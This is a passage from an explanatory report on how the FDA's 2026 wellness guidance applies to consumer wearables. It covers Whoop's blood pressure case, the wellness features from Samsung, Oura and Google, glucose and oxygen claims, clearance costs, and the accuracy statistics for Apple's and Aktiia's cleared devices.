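Cooley attributes the new policy to a change in what the FDA considers low risk. The FDA has not explained why a function it associated with stroke and premature death in July was acceptable six months later. Validation is probably part of the reason, because accurate readings are less likely to give false reassurance. But a well-tested band will still be wrong for some people, and the guidance does not address the chain of errors the FDA described in its letter.

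About half of American adults have hypertension, so any company that sells a blood pressure band to many customers will have some who use it to monitor their condition. The FDA has not said whether a company that learns of this must warn those customers, must exclude them or can do nothing.

### How closely Example 7 matches Whoop's band

The product in Example 7 looks a lot like Whoop's. Both are worn on the wrist, assess activity and recovery, report sleep and pulse, and estimate blood pressure with PPG. Recovery is one of Whoop's three main metrics, along with sleep and strain.

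In Example 7, the FDA left out the colored gauge, cuff calibration and promotional text that had caused trouble, so a company cannot use the example to find out whether Whoop's original screen would have passed.

It also has no medical features, while Whoop's band has a cleared electrocardiogram that detects atrial fibrillation. That is plainly a medical use, so the FDA's warning about medical claims for any one function, taken literally, would disqualify the whole band.

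When the FDA closed Whoop's case, it treated Blood Pressure Insights as a separate product rather than applying the warning that way. This suggests that a wellness feature can be on the same band as a medical one, at least when the FDA has cleared the medical one. The case is less useful to a company whose other feature makes medical claims without clearance.

Karow also objects that Whoop sells the blood pressure feature in the same pricing tier as its cleared heart features, which gives it some of their medical credibility while Whoop tells the FDA that it isn't medical. The guidance has no rule about bundling, but the FDA could treat the practice as evidence of intended use.

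### What the closeout letter decided

The new guidance did not end Whoop's case by itself, and the FDA kept the warning letter open for another five months. When Karow checked in January, Whoop seemed to have removed claims that the feature was "medical" or "clinical grade" but otherwise left its interface and marketing alone.

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a two-paragraph *Closeout Letter* (2026), signed by Angela Krueger, the CDRH official who had also signed the warning letter. The FDA cited Whoop's changes to the feature and its labeling, along with the updated guidance, and said it "does not intend to enforce the device statutory and regulatory requirements" for the feature "as modified".

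The FDA has said only that it won't enforce its rules against Whoop's feature. Krueger did not withdraw the agency's earlier conclusion that the feature is a device, so SGB Media went too far in describing her letter as "relieving the company of its responsibility to comply" with FDA rules.

The decision is also narrow. Krueger wrote that it does not extend to any other Whoop product or feature, or to "other modifications" of this one. That limit is awkward because the software is in beta and Whoop tells users to expect updates. If the company changes the gauge or the algorithm, the letter may no longer cover it. Krueger named an official whom Whoop can ask about future changes, but did not require Whoop to get permission for them. Like any other company, Whoop can still rely on the general guidance for an updated version.

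The trade publication SGI Europe wrote that the closeout "sets a precedent" for other wearable makers. It shows that the FDA is willing to apply the new policy to a real blood pressure feature. But the agency did not list the changes that satisfied it, so competitors cannot copy them with confidence.

The closeout letter also contains no finding about accuracy. The word "validated" does not appear in it, although validation is a condition of Example 7. The FDA may have looked at Whoop's data during their talks, but it has not said so. The closeout is therefore not evidence that the morning estimate is right.

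### What Whoop says it changed

Public descriptions of the changes come mostly from the company. A Whoop spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had adjusted the dial's boundaries so that the feature would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically. According to Android Authority, which relied on a Bloomberg report, Whoop also agreed to remove the labels "normal" and "elevated" from readings and to describe the feature's purpose as wellness.

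These changes fit the guidance's ban on references to clinical conditions and diagnostic thresholds. But Whoop has not said where the new boundaries are or how it chose them, so other developers can't use them to work out what kind of zones the FDA accepts.

Whoop told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual". If so, the software that estimates blood pressure did not have to improve for the feature to pass. A wrong estimate could still reassure someone with hypertension, although the app would no longer label the reading "normal".

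In a version of its launch article, *Blood Pressure Insights*, on its Australian site in July 2026, Whoop also asks users for three cuff readings at setup instead of one. That could make the calibration more reliable, because a single reading may be unusually high or low. Whoop does not say whether it made this change for the FDA. Whoop also writes there that "higher blood pressure can make it harder to sleep well", which is close to the causal link that the FDA objected to in 2025.

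The same article replaces the figures of 11,000 users and 32,000 sessions with "thousands of users and sleep sessions" and still gives no error figures. Whoop has elsewhere described its evidence as "rigorous data validation", but its US page *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, still online in late June, said that Whoop had tested the feature internally and that the feature "has not been independently validated". Internal testing may be enough for the FDA, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether the estimates follow changes in blood pressure or mostly repeat the calibration.

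Whoop has also been unclear about how long a calibration lasts. In its reply to the FDA, it described a "one-time calibration", but in a 2025 notice to members it recommended "regular calibration" to keep the feature as accurate as possible.

A week after the closeout, the US page still listed the blood pressure feature among "medical-grade health and performance insights" and still said that the FDA considered the feature an unapproved medical device. Whoop probably just hadn't updated the page. But "medical-grade" is one of the few phrases that the FDA both quoted in 2025 and expressly prohibited in 2026.

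## Which consumer devices and measurements are affected

One watch can contain both regulated features and wellness features, so "FDA-cleared" may describe only some of its measurements. Samsung (2026) lists three functions of its Galaxy Watches that the FDA has authorized or cleared: detecting signs of sleep apnea, recording electrocardiograms and flagging irregular heart rhythms. Since 31 March 2026, Samsung has also offered US owners of the same watches a blood pressure feature that lacks FDA clearance.

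### Blood pressure

The January guidance changed the rules most for blood pressure. In September 2025, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) warned the public about unauthorized devices that claim to "measure or estimate" it. Oura quotes the FDA's reasoning at the time, that such products were "not intended solely for a general wellness use and are not low risk". The 2026 guidance reversed that position, but the FDA's *Safety Communications* list still carried the warning in March 2026, so the agency was warning consumers about a type of product that it had told companies it might not regulate.

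Four companies now offer blood pressure features as wellness tools, and their users see very different things:

| Feature | What the user sees | When | Cuff calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoop Blood Pressure Insights | Systolic and diastolic estimates with a range | Every morning | At setup |
| Samsung blood pressure monitoring | Systolic and diastolic readings | On demand | Every 28 days |
| Oura Blood Pressure Signals | A notice, but only if the software finds a pattern | Over 30-day periods | None |
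| Google Blood Pressure Trends | A trend | Monthly | None |

Samsung has sold its blood pressure monitoring feature in other countries since 2020 and brought it to the US 12 weeks after the guidance came out. It works on the Galaxy Watch4 and later models. When reporters asked about clearance, Samsung said the feature is for wellness, is "not subject to FDA clearance" and fits the January update, according to Android Authority's *Samsung brings BP monitoring to Galaxy Watches in the US* (2026).

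The FDA wants companies to validate values such as systolic and diastolic readings. Samsung says the monthly calibration is "to ensure accuracy", but its announcement gives no error figures. Those figures would be useful because a study found that a Samsung watch's readings were biased toward the calibration value.

The announcement could also conflict with the FDA's limits on claims. The FDA disqualifies sensing products whose advertising refers to specific diseases. Samsung writes that 119.9 million American adults had high blood pressure in 2025 and that the condition can lead to heart disease and stroke if not managed properly, then presents the watch as a way for people to learn more about their health. Read literally, the policy could exclude the feature because of this passage. Samsung could answer that the statistics are background and that it goes on to say the feature is not intended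 to prevent or diagnose high blood pressure, but a smaller company would still be unwise to copy the text.

Samsung is also replacing a vague metric with a more specific one. *Samsung discontinues Vascular Load feature on Galaxy Watches in US* (Simons, 2026) reported in July that the company would remove an experimental score for "vascular stress" from American watches late that month and replace it with a feature called Blood Pressure Trend. According to *Your Galaxy Watch is losing a health feature* (Vivek, 2026), the replacement needs another device, presumably the calibration cuff.

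**Oura** began to roll out Blood Pressure Signals in the US, India and the United Arab Emirates on 16 June 2026, and has since added the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other markets. The ring records PPG signals at night, and the software needs at least 15 nights of data to build a baseline. It then looks for patterns over a 30-day period. The feature never shows a figure in mmHg. The app notifies the user if the software finds a pattern "worth your attention". Otherwise, the feature gives no result and stays in a neutral state labeled "actively monitoring".

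This design avoids displaying a number that might be wrong, but a user who gets no notice can't tell whether their blood pressure is healthy or the software missed a problem. Oura acknowledges that the feature "cannot diagnose or rule out any condition". Another view in the app shows overnight dips related to blood pressure and how they change over time, according to TechTarget's *Oura launches new health features with new ring release*. Doctors classify patients by that dip, so Oura has to be careful how it describes a small one.

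The riskiest part of Oura's design may be the log where users enter readings from an ordinary cuff, which the app labels "Normal", "Elevated" or "High" using American Heart Association ranges. These are clinical categories, and Whoop reportedly agreed to remove two of the same words from its own estimates. Oura has a better case than Whoop for keeping the labels because they describe cuff readings, and the logged numbers do not affect Blood Pressure Signals. But the log also appears on the Blood Pressure Signals screen, and the FDA's ban on diagnostic thresholds covers the whole user interface. Showing the labels only on a separate screen would be safer.

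Oura had wanted a larger change than the guidance made. In December 2025 its chief executive, Tom Hale, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that makers had to choose between limiting their features to stay in the wellness category and accepting slower development. He proposed a third category, "digital health screeners", for features that screen for conditions such as high blood pressure and sleep apnea. These features would have to meet accuracy standards but would not go through the full process for a diagnostic device. After the guidance came out, Oura wrote that this vision had "moved one step closer to reality". Its chief medical officer, Ricky Bloomfield, welcomed a clearer framework for blood pressure estimates, metabolic tracking and notifications.

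Oura did not name a product that it would build or change because of the guidance, but Blood Pressure Signals followed five months later. The FDA did not create the category Hale proposed, and screening is still a medical purpose, so Oura is developing two blood pressure tools. One is a wellness feature that Jason Russell, an Oura vice president, told MedTech Dive would nudge users to see a doctor "in thoughtful ways with careful wording". The other, which Oura is still studying, is meant to find hidden hypertension risk, and Russell said the FDA would regulate it.

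**Google.** *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) announced Google's version in August as part of a set of health tools. It reached the Pixel Watch 3, 4 and 5 on 24 September (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*). A month later, subscribers with the screenless Fitbit Air band began to get it. They had to wear the band for at least five consecutive days in October to see a result (Rojas, 2026, *Google brings blood pressure tracking to screenless Fitbit Air*).

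The watch collects pulse and movement data all month and summarizes them on the first day of the next. It needs no cuff, but the wearer can't take a reading on demand. Android Authority's *Pixel Watch 5 could become your early warning system with Health Guardian* (2026) reports that Google trained the model on more than a billion minutes of data from over 500,000 people and tested it against 24-hour blood pressure monitors. Google's announcement gives no error figure.

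Mehta's headline describes a watch that flags the risk of hypertension, which shows how easily people mistake such a feature for a medical one. Thng states nearly the opposite, that the feature is "not a prescreener for hypertension". The FDA looks mainly at what the seller claims, so a reporter's headline does not change the product's status. The same words in a Google advertisement would have disqualified the product from general wellness status.

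Google calls Blood Pressure Trends "Vascular Stress" in Japan and Mexico. It doesn't explain why, but differences in device law are a likely reason.

### Blood glucose

A product that pierces the skin to measure glucose is outside the policy, even if the maker sells it only to healthy people who are curious about their diet.

Many glucose products for healthy people use regulated sensors. The smart ring maker Ultrahuman sells a glucose tracker, M2 Live, that takes its readings from Abbott's Lingo sensors (Cooper, 2026, *Ultrahuman's M2 Live is an updated glucose tracker for metabolic tracking*). Lingo has a filament that sits under the skin, so it is a medical device even if the app that uses it is marketed for food and fitness. Oura leaves this limit out of its summary of the guidance, writing that a glucose product can qualify as a general wellness product if it is for nutrition or fitness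 and tells people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. A developer who followed only that advice could end up with a product like the microneedle one in Example 8, which does not qualify.

#### The 2024 warning

In *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024), the FDA told consumers not to buy any smartwatch or smart ring that claims to measure glucose without piercing the skin. The agency said that dozens of companies made such products and that it had not authorized, cleared or approved any of them. The warning did not cover watches that only display data from an authorized glucose sensor.

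The FDA was most worried about people with diabetes. Someone who sees a falsely high glucose reading may take too much insulin, and the resulting low blood sugar can cause confusion, coma or death within hours.

By February 2026, a month after issuing the guidance, the FDA had not withdrawn or changed its warning about watches and rings that claim to measure glucose. The two documents overlap without quite contradicting each other. The warning applies to "any" such device, which would include a validated wellness ring, but it is advice to consumers about what not to rely on, while the guidance describes when the FDA is unlikely to act against companies. The FDA would need to rewrite the warning if a company produced a ring with good evidence behind it, but until then the warning remains sound advice for buyers.

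#### Products that claim to read glucose

No credible non-invasive glucose monitor appears to be on sale. Glucose absorbs light weakly, and water in the tissue absorbs much more, so an ordinary optical sensor in a ring can't easily detect glucose. Some products instead use signals such as pulse and movement to roughly estimate how the body is handling sugar.

One example is the Pin Pulse ring, which was funded on Kickstarter and has a full retail price of $499. The wearer takes a five-minute glucose measurement after an eight-hour fast or a couple of hours after a meal, and the app returns a label such as "low" or "moderate" without a number. Wareable's *Pin Pulse review* found that the app often couldn't complete the analysis, and rated the reviewer's glucose as normal whenever it could. The ring also works with another brand's app, which made the reviewer suspect that it was rebranded hardware.

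A string of normal results is weak evidence that the sensor works, because a ring that always displayed "normal" would be right for most healthy people. A useful test would have to include people with high glucose or compare readings before and after a sugary drink. The drink test is harder for a buyer to run at home when the ring shows labels instead of numbers, because a large rise in glucose could stay within one label.

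Another ring maker, Circular, showed two models with glucose insights at a trade fair in Berlin in September. The company calls the insights wellness information but has not disclosed what users will see, according to *Circular Unveils Ring 3 Pro and Slim With Glucose Insights* (Ticong, 2026). The more expensive model also uses an electrocardiogram to detect atrial fibrillation, so it would combine a wellness claim with a plainly medical one.

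Larger companies have not launched a glucose reading. In June, *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking* (Gonzales, 2026) described the feature as still a rumor. *Smart ring reads your sweat to measure glucose, ketones, and more* (Azania, 2026) describes a prototype ring, built by researchers at the University of California San Diego, that measures glucose, ketones and other substances in sweat. The ring does detect glucose itself, but a company would have to show that glucose in sweat reliably tracks glucose in blood before it displayed a blood glucose value.

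#### Insulin resistance

Google's Insulin Resistance Trends feature gives a monthly indication of how well the body responds to insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into cells. It does not estimate glucose. To develop it, Google ran a study called WEAR-ME with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. Participants wore a Fitbit or Pixel Watch and had blood tests, and the researchers trained a neural network to find links between the device data and the test results. They published a paper in Nature in March 2026, according to Engadget's *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure*.

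The model uses resting heart rate, step count and sleep patterns, among other data. People who are inactive and have a high resting heart rate are more likely to be insulin resistant, so the result may partly reflect fitness. That could still be useful to someone who wants a reason to exercise more, but such a model might easily miss a fit person with an inherited tendency to diabetes.

The feature's name may be a bigger legal problem than its accuracy. Google says the feature is for wellness and does not screen for diabetes, but doctors consider insulin resistance a condition that often precedes type 2 diabetes, and the FDA bans references to "clinical conditions" in sensing products. In Example 8, the FDA accepted "insulin response to certain foods" as a wellness claim. That phrase describes a normal body function, while "resistance" suggests a problem. Google calls the feature "metabolic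 stress trends" in Japan and Mexico, which would be easier to defend in the US.

### Oxygen, heart rate variability, sleep and activity

For most other common measurements, the guidance put existing practice in writing. Makary said at CES that the FDA had already allowed pulse rate and oxygen saturation in some wellness products but not other measurements, and that "it didn't always make a lot of sense from the outside" (The Daily Upside, *Wearable Wellness Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules*). Step counts, workouts and hours slept were uncontroversial long before the guidance. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, is now on the FDA's list of examples, but fitness companies had used it for years to estimate recovery.

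Google shows oxygen saturation, heart rate variability, breathing rate, skin temperature and resting heart rate on one screen and describes them as "well-being insights". All five have medical uses in hospitals, but here they are for people who want to follow their own trends.

Some wearables with nearly identical hardware measure blood oxygen as regulated medical devices. The FDA cleared the circul pro, a ring, as a pulse oximeter for spot checks and continuous data collection. In December 2024, Movano Health announced clearance for the oximeter in its EvieMED ring, which allows its use in clinical trials and in monitoring patients at home, according to AASM's *FDA clears pulse oximeter in EvieMED Ring*. The EvieMED also counts calories and tracks sleep, so it is another device with both regulated and general wellness features.

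#### How accurate oxygen readings are

An oximeter shines red and infrared light into the skin. Hemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than hemoglobin that doesn't. The device compares how strongly the two signals pulse with each heartbeat and converts the ratio into a percentage, using a curve its maker fitted to measurements from volunteers. A fingertip clip measures light passing through the finger, while a watch measures light reflected from the wrist, where the pulse signal is weaker, so movement, cold skin and a loose strap interfere more with the reading.

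Skin pigment also absorbs light. Studies of hospital oximeters have found that they overestimate oxygen more often in patients with darker skin, which can hide a dangerously low level. Wearables use the same principle and may have the same problem. Movano said in its own press release that one study found its ring accurate for people with darker skin. That ring went through FDA review, but a company that sells an oxygen reading for hiking doesn't have to report results by skin tone.

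Errors in blood oxygen readings matter less for a wellness user than for a patient. A healthy hiker at sea level will almost always have a saturation in the high nineties, so a two-point error makes no practical difference. The same error could matter to someone with lung disease whose doctor has set a minimum level.

The FDA has been stricter about devices for babies. On the day it issued the blood pressure warning, it also published *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* (2025), which covers devices that measure oxygen levels, heart rate, breathing and temperature. It had already objected to Owlet's monitoring sock in 2021.

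Google's Breathing Emergency Detection gives an ordinary oxygen sensor a much more medical function. If the wearer's oxygen drops dangerously low and they don't respond, the watch can call emergency services. Thng says the FDA has not cleared or evaluated the feature. Google offers it only in certain European countries, where it carries the CE mark that medical devices need. The company warns that poor blood flow to the skin and pigmentation such as wrist tattoos may cause false alarms. In the US, the same watch shows wellness trends but does not make the emergency calls.

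#### Sleep breathing and early signs of illness

Sleep duration is easy to classify as general wellness, but measuring breathing during sleep comes close to diagnosing a condition. Samsung's FDA-authorized feature checks for signs of moderate to severe sleep apnea over two nights. Oura's Nighttime Breathing shows how often breathing disruptions occur over 30 days and labels the pattern from "steady" to "highly varied". Russell told MedTech Dive that Oura cannot flag sleep apnea.

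If a user's breathing pattern is highly varied, Oura suggests considering a visit to a health professional, especially for users with daytime fatigue, morning headaches or snoring, which are typical symptoms of apnea. It may also direct American users to ResMed, which makes equipment for treating apnea. Each message can be within the FDA's limits on notifications, but Oura's choice to refer users to an apnea company from a breathing score suggests screening.

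Mehta writes that several weeks of data from Google's sleep breathing feature can show users how likely they are to have sleep apnea, while Google says the metric does not screen for it. If Mehta were right about the app, Google's disclaimer would not be enough.

Symptom Radar, which Oura launched in 2024, may be harder to fit within the new guidance than the company's blood pressure feature. It compares temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and heart rate variability with the wearer's usual values and reports "no", "minor" or "major" signs of strain. That sounds like a wellness function, but Oura says on its help page that the feature looks for early signs of common respiratory illnesses, "like a cold or the flu". Looking for signs of a specific disease such as flu resembles screening. Oura could remove the problem by deleting that sentence, though the FDA has little reason to pursue a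 feature whose usual advice is to rest.

### Lactate, hemoglobin and electrolytes

Example 9 of the guidance describes a wearable that monitors all three for elite athletes. The FDA names no real product, and it is unclear whether any single device on sale matches the description.

Sports companies have sold products that cover parts of the example. Nix makes a patch that estimates how much fluid and electrolyte an athlete loses in sweat. The Moxy sensor, strapped over a muscle, uses light to measure oxygen and hemoglobin in the tissue. Neither quite matches the example, because sweat losses don't directly show the electrolyte balance in the blood, and the Moxy gives hemoglobin on a relative scale, so a coach can't compare its figure with a laboratory result. To measure lactate, athletes usually prick a finger or earlobe and test the blood with a handheld meter.

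The wearable in the FDA's example "displays values from cleared devices or ranges from the wearable's optical sensor". A company could therefore import a lactate value from a cleared meter, show it next to training data, and use its own sensor only for ranges. The meter would still be a regulated device. This product would probably be easier to build than an optical lactate sensor, and the company would have to validate only the ranges from its own hardware.

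### Wellness and regulated versions of each measurement

| Measurement | Wellness version | Regulated version | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Whoop, Samsung, Oura and Google features for following one's own readings or trends | Home cuff monitors; Oura's planned tool for hypertension risk | Any claim to detect or manage hypertension. Clinical-looking values also need validation. |
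| Blood glucose | Non-invasive estimates for nutrition, if validated; no credible product appears to be on sale | Fingerstick meters; sensors under the skin, such as Lingo | Piercing the skin, or use in managing diabetes |
| Insulin resistance | Google's monthly trend, though its name is a risk | A test that screens for or diagnoses diabetes | A claim to find or manage a disease |
| Oxygen saturation | Readings for exercise and hiking; Google's vitals screen | The circul pro and EvieMED oximeters; infant monitors | Monitoring patients or babies, or warning of an emergency |
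| Heart rate and heart rate variability | Recovery and training trends | Samsung's irregular rhythm notifications | Looking for a heart rhythm disorder |
| Breathing during sleep | Oura's Nighttime Breathing; Google's sleep breathing trends | Samsung's sleep apnea feature | Looking for sleep apnea, whether or not the app names it |
| Steps, workouts and hours slept | Ordinary fitness trackers | Software that uses the same data to assess a disease | A medical claim |
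| Lactate, hemoglobin and electrolytes | The athletes' wearable in Example 9, if validated | Blood tests and handheld meters | Taking blood, or diagnosing a condition such as anemia |

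## When to seek FDA clearance instead

A company should seek clearance if its product is only useful when it can name a disease. Bloomfield, Oura's chief medical officer, gave blood pressure as an example in a January interview with MedTech Dive. Users can't do much if they're told they have "signs of a cardiovascular condition", he said, so the app has to tell them they may have high blood pressure.

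Oura chose not to seek FDA authorization for Symptom Radar. Bloomfield said the model had detected COVID 2.75 days earlier than a test. But telling users that they might have COVID would probably have required a De Novo request and taken years, so the app mentions only minor or major signs.

### What clearance permits

Without FDA permission, a company can't advertise a wearable as finding hypertension, matching a clinical monitor or guiding a dose of medicine. With permission, it can make such claims only within the device's "indications for use", the statement of what the device does and for whom. Apple's watch may tell wearers that they might have hypertension, but Apple may not promote the feature for diagnosing it or for checking whether treatment works. Aktiia, a Swiss company, may sell its wristband as a blood pressure monitor. Neither device's indications mention choosing a treatment.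 To advertise that use, a company would need evidence for it specifically. In its draft guidance on cuffless devices, the FDA asks companies to state how people will use the output, such as for general monitoring, diagnosing hypertension or monitoring during surgery.

### Fees, review times and studies

The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists the fees for submissions from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027:

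| Submission | Standard fee | Small business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Most device makers also pay $13,785 a year to register, so a company that submits one 510(k) pays the FDA $42,438 in its first year at the standard rates. A company that doesn't know how the FDA would classify its product can ask through a 513(g) request, which costs $8,596.

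The wait may matter more than the fees. The investment bank BTIG found that 510(k) clearance took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026 (MedTech Dive, 2026). Premarket approval took about 599 days, though a few very slow cases raised that average. A draft agreement between the FDA and industry would lower the agency's goal for 510(k) decisions from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032 (MedTech Dive, 2026).

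The FDA took longer than average to clear two recent blood pressure products. It received Apple's submission on 21 February 2025 and cleared it 202 days later. It took 222 days to clear a fingertip monitor from Biozen, a small company (FDA, 2026).

These figures don't include the time and money a company spends on studies before it submits. The FDA may also require a more expensive route, either a De Novo request or premarket approval, if a cuffless device has a new intended use or new technology that raises different safety questions. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA "strongly" recommends that companies consult the agency early.

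Apple avoided a De Novo request by comparing its hypertension alert with Viz HCM, hospital software that looks for a heart muscle disease in electrocardiograms. The two products use different signals to look for different diseases. But Apple argued that both are software that flags a single possible condition for follow-up, and the FDA agreed. The maker of another hypertension alert could now compare its product with Apple's, which is a much closer match.

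### Apple's notification without a reading

Apple's feature analyzes PPG data from the watch over 30-day periods and notifies wearers if it finds patterns that suggest hypertension. It never shows a blood pressure figure. It is for adults aged 22 and over who have no hypertension diagnosis and are not pregnant.

Apple built the model in two steps, according to its 510(k) summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter. It first trained a neural network on unlabeled watch data from more than 86,000 people so that the network could learn the general features of the signal. It then trained a simpler model on top of that network to separate people with and without hypertension, using data from more than 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home.

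For the main study, Apple enrolled 2,229 people without a hypertension diagnosis. They wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with an FDA-cleared home monitor. Apple counted people as having hypertension if their average was at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic. It analyzed the 1,863 participants who provided at least 15 days of usable data.

The feature notified 41.2% of people with hypertension (its sensitivity) and correctly did not notify 92.3% of people without it (its specificity). Sensitivity was higher, at 53.7%, for stage 2 hypertension, the more severe form. These results beat the goals Apple had set in advance, but those goals were modest. According to the PMDA, Japan's device regulator, they were 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity, so the feature could have met them while missing more than two-thirds of cases.

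The feature also works better for some people than others. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was about 31% lower in people under 60 than in older people, and about 33% lower in people with a body mass index of 30 or less than in heavier people. It is therefore more likely to miss hypertension in younger and lighter people, who may also have less reason to suspect it. Apple found no significant difference by skin tone, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one.

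### What happens to 1,000 users

The number of correct notifications depends on prevalence, the share of users who have hypertension. Apple's summary uses 31.4%, or 314 of every 1,000 users. Of those 314, 41.2% get a correct notification, which is 129 people. Of the other 686, 7.7% get a false one, which is 53 people.

| | Notified | Not notified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has hypertension | 129 | 185 | 314 |
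| Does not have hypertension | 53 | 633 | 686 |
| Total | 182 | 818 | 1,000 |

The feature correctly flags 129 people, wrongly flags 53 and misses 185. About 71% of those it notifies have hypertension, so a notification is a good reason to check with a cuff. A month without a notification is much less informative, because it only lowers a user's chance of having hypertension from 31% to 23%.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Utah got similar results when they applied Apple's figures to US population data. They estimated that 69% of people who get a notification have hypertension and that 79% of people who don't get one are free of it, according to MedTech Dive.

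A larger share of notifications would be wrong in a group with less hypertension. If only 100 of the 1,000 users had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 41 correct notifications and 69 false ones. These numbers apply only roughly to younger users, because the feature's sensitivity is lower and its specificity higher in people under 60.

False notifications also build up over time. Apple followed 187 people without hypertension through six 30-day periods spread over two years, and specificity fell to 86.4%. At that rate, about 93 of the 686 users without hypertension would eventually get a false notification. Apple did not report long-term sensitivity, so it isn't clear how many of the 185 missed users the feature would catch later.

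### Aktiia's wristband with readings

The FDA cleared Aktiia's G0 system on 2 July 2025, less than two weeks before it sent Whoop the warning letter. The system includes a wristband with a green PPG sensor, an arm cuff for calibration and an app that shows blood pressure and pulse. It is cleared only for spot checks at home by adults aged 22 to 59, who must calibrate it with the cuff every 24 hours.

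Aktiia designed its trial around that daily calibration. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Performance and Safety of the Aktiia Spot-check Optical Blood* describes a plan for at least 85 people to attend three visits over 23 hours, to test readings for almost a full day after calibration. Participants sat still while researchers compared the wristband with double auscultation, in which two observers measure blood pressure using a stethoscope.

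According to the 510(k) summary reproduced on Innolitics's website, the wristband met the ISO accuracy standard for people who were seated and relaxed. The summary does not give the mean error or standard deviation for blood pressure, but it does give results for pulse. Aktiia analyzed 1,273 pulse measurements from 85 people, and the typical error was within the company's target of 3 beats per minute.

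The missing figures matter because a band that mostly repeats its calibration reading can pass a seated test, especially within a day of calibration. Aktiia took some of the pulse measurements while deliberately changing participants' blood pressure, so it may also have tested whether the band tracks such changes, but the summary doesn't report that result. The FDA's reviewers saw more data than the public can, but a buyer can't calculate from the summary how far a reading might be from their actual blood pressure.

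### Whether the wellness policy weakens the reason to seek clearance

The 2026 guidance weakens the reason to seek clearance most for products like Aktiia's, which show blood pressure readings. Samsung shows systolic and diastolic readings without clearance and asks users to calibrate every 28 days, while Aktiia's users must calibrate daily. Samsung's longer interval doesn't mean its readings stay accurate for longer. No regulator had to approve that interval, whereas Aktiia had to limit its indications to what it had tested. Aktiia went through FDA review and ended up with the less convenient product, and it can't offer that product to people over 59, who are more likely to have hypertension.

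A company whose wearable shows readings can now save at least $42,438 in standard first-year fees and several months of review by dropping its medical claims. It still needs validation evidence, but it can choose a smaller study and keep the results private. Some companies will surely prefer this option, particularly if most of their customers are athletes.

The guidance has less effect on products like Apple's, because a notification that names hypertension is still outside the wellness policy. But a wellness app can suggest seeing a health professional without giving a reason, and some users will get the same benefit from that. They won't have sensitivity and specificity figures like Apple's to judge how reliable the suggestion is.

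Clearance also gives a company permission to sell its product, which enforcement discretion does not. When the FDA cleared Apple's feature, it also approved a plan for future changes. Apple can retrain the model or reduce the amount of data it needs without another 510(k), as long as it tests the new version in the agreed way. Whoop has no such assurance about changes to its feature.

Biozen still wanted clearance after the guidance and received it four months later, but it had submitted in September 2025, when most of the work was already done. It will take another year or two of submissions to see whether companies are choosing the wellness route instead.

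### What happened to Oura's clearance effort

Oura announced in October 2025 that it was seeking clearance for a feature that would look for signs of high blood pressure. According to MedTech Dive, the company planned to combine ring data with users' answers about family history, medication and lifestyle, and to report no signs, moderate signs or major signs.

Oura then released Blood Pressure Signals as a wellness feature in June 2026. This product is separate from the regulated tool that Russell described to MedTech Dive, which is the subject of the 2025 study. Some people assumed the two were the same, and an August update to the5krunner's *Oura Aims for Inclusion in the Growing List of Wearables Targeting Hypertension* (2025) wrongly states that the feature from the study "has since shipped" under the new name.

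The study began in December 2025. It aims to enroll 2 million participants and is expected to finish in May 2027, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah. The entry still listed the study as recruiting in April 2026. If Oura waits for the full results and the FDA takes an average time to review them, clearance would come around October 2027.

Oura's study will judge the algorithm mainly by whether it agrees with what participants report about their own hypertension, a weakness that the study's size won't fix. Oura cites an estimate that 46% of adults with hypertension don't know they have it. If the ring correctly flagged one of them, the study would count that as a false alarm. It would also count a missed case when the ring correctly didn't flag someone whose medication keeps their blood pressure normal. Apple avoided both problems by enrolling only undiagnosed people and measuring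 their blood pressure. Oura will also compare its results with participants' own blood pressure measurements, but only as an additional outcome. The FDA may well give that comparison more weight.

### Oura's "digital health screener" proposal

Oura would prefer an easier route for this kind of feature. Hale proposed a class of "digital health screeners," and Bloomfield explained how it might work. A company would validate its basic sensors, such as the one for heart rate, and then run a large study of each screening feature. It would follow some of the rules for ordinary medical devices, including those on design and labeling, and might have to monitor the product after launch. But it would mostly register the feature itself. The FDA could see the study results "for reference" but would not have to approve them before the feature went on sale.

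Bloomfield mainly argues that a screener carries less risk than a diagnostic device because a doctor still has to confirm the result. That holds for false alarms, which a few cuff readings can usually correct, but less so for missed cases, because someone who gets no alert may never go to the doctor. Even Apple's feature, which the FDA reviewed, misses 59% of people with hypertension in a month. Under Oura's proposal, a company could launch a feature that missed 90% before the FDA had judged whether that was acceptable.

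The nonprofit ECRI Institute, which studies the safety of medical technology, cautioned in 2023 that unregulated wearables vary in accuracy and privacy, and that little research has examined how well they predict health outcomes.

Bloomfield expected devices that show systolic and diastolic figures to remain under FDA review, because people can use the figures to diagnose hypertension. He wanted lighter rules for alerts without numbers. The FDA's 2026 guidance instead allows devices to show the numbers as a wellness feature and still requires permission for the alerts. Oura could reasonably argue that this is backward, since a user can compare a reading of 150/95 with the clinical threshold in seconds.

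The screener class is still a proposal. Bloomfield thinks the FDA could make most of the changes itself, though a law would be stronger. He said in January that the agency had given Oura no direct feedback on the idea. The proposal is also less urgent now that other companies can cite Apple's cleared feature in an ordinary 510(k).

### The TEMPO pilot

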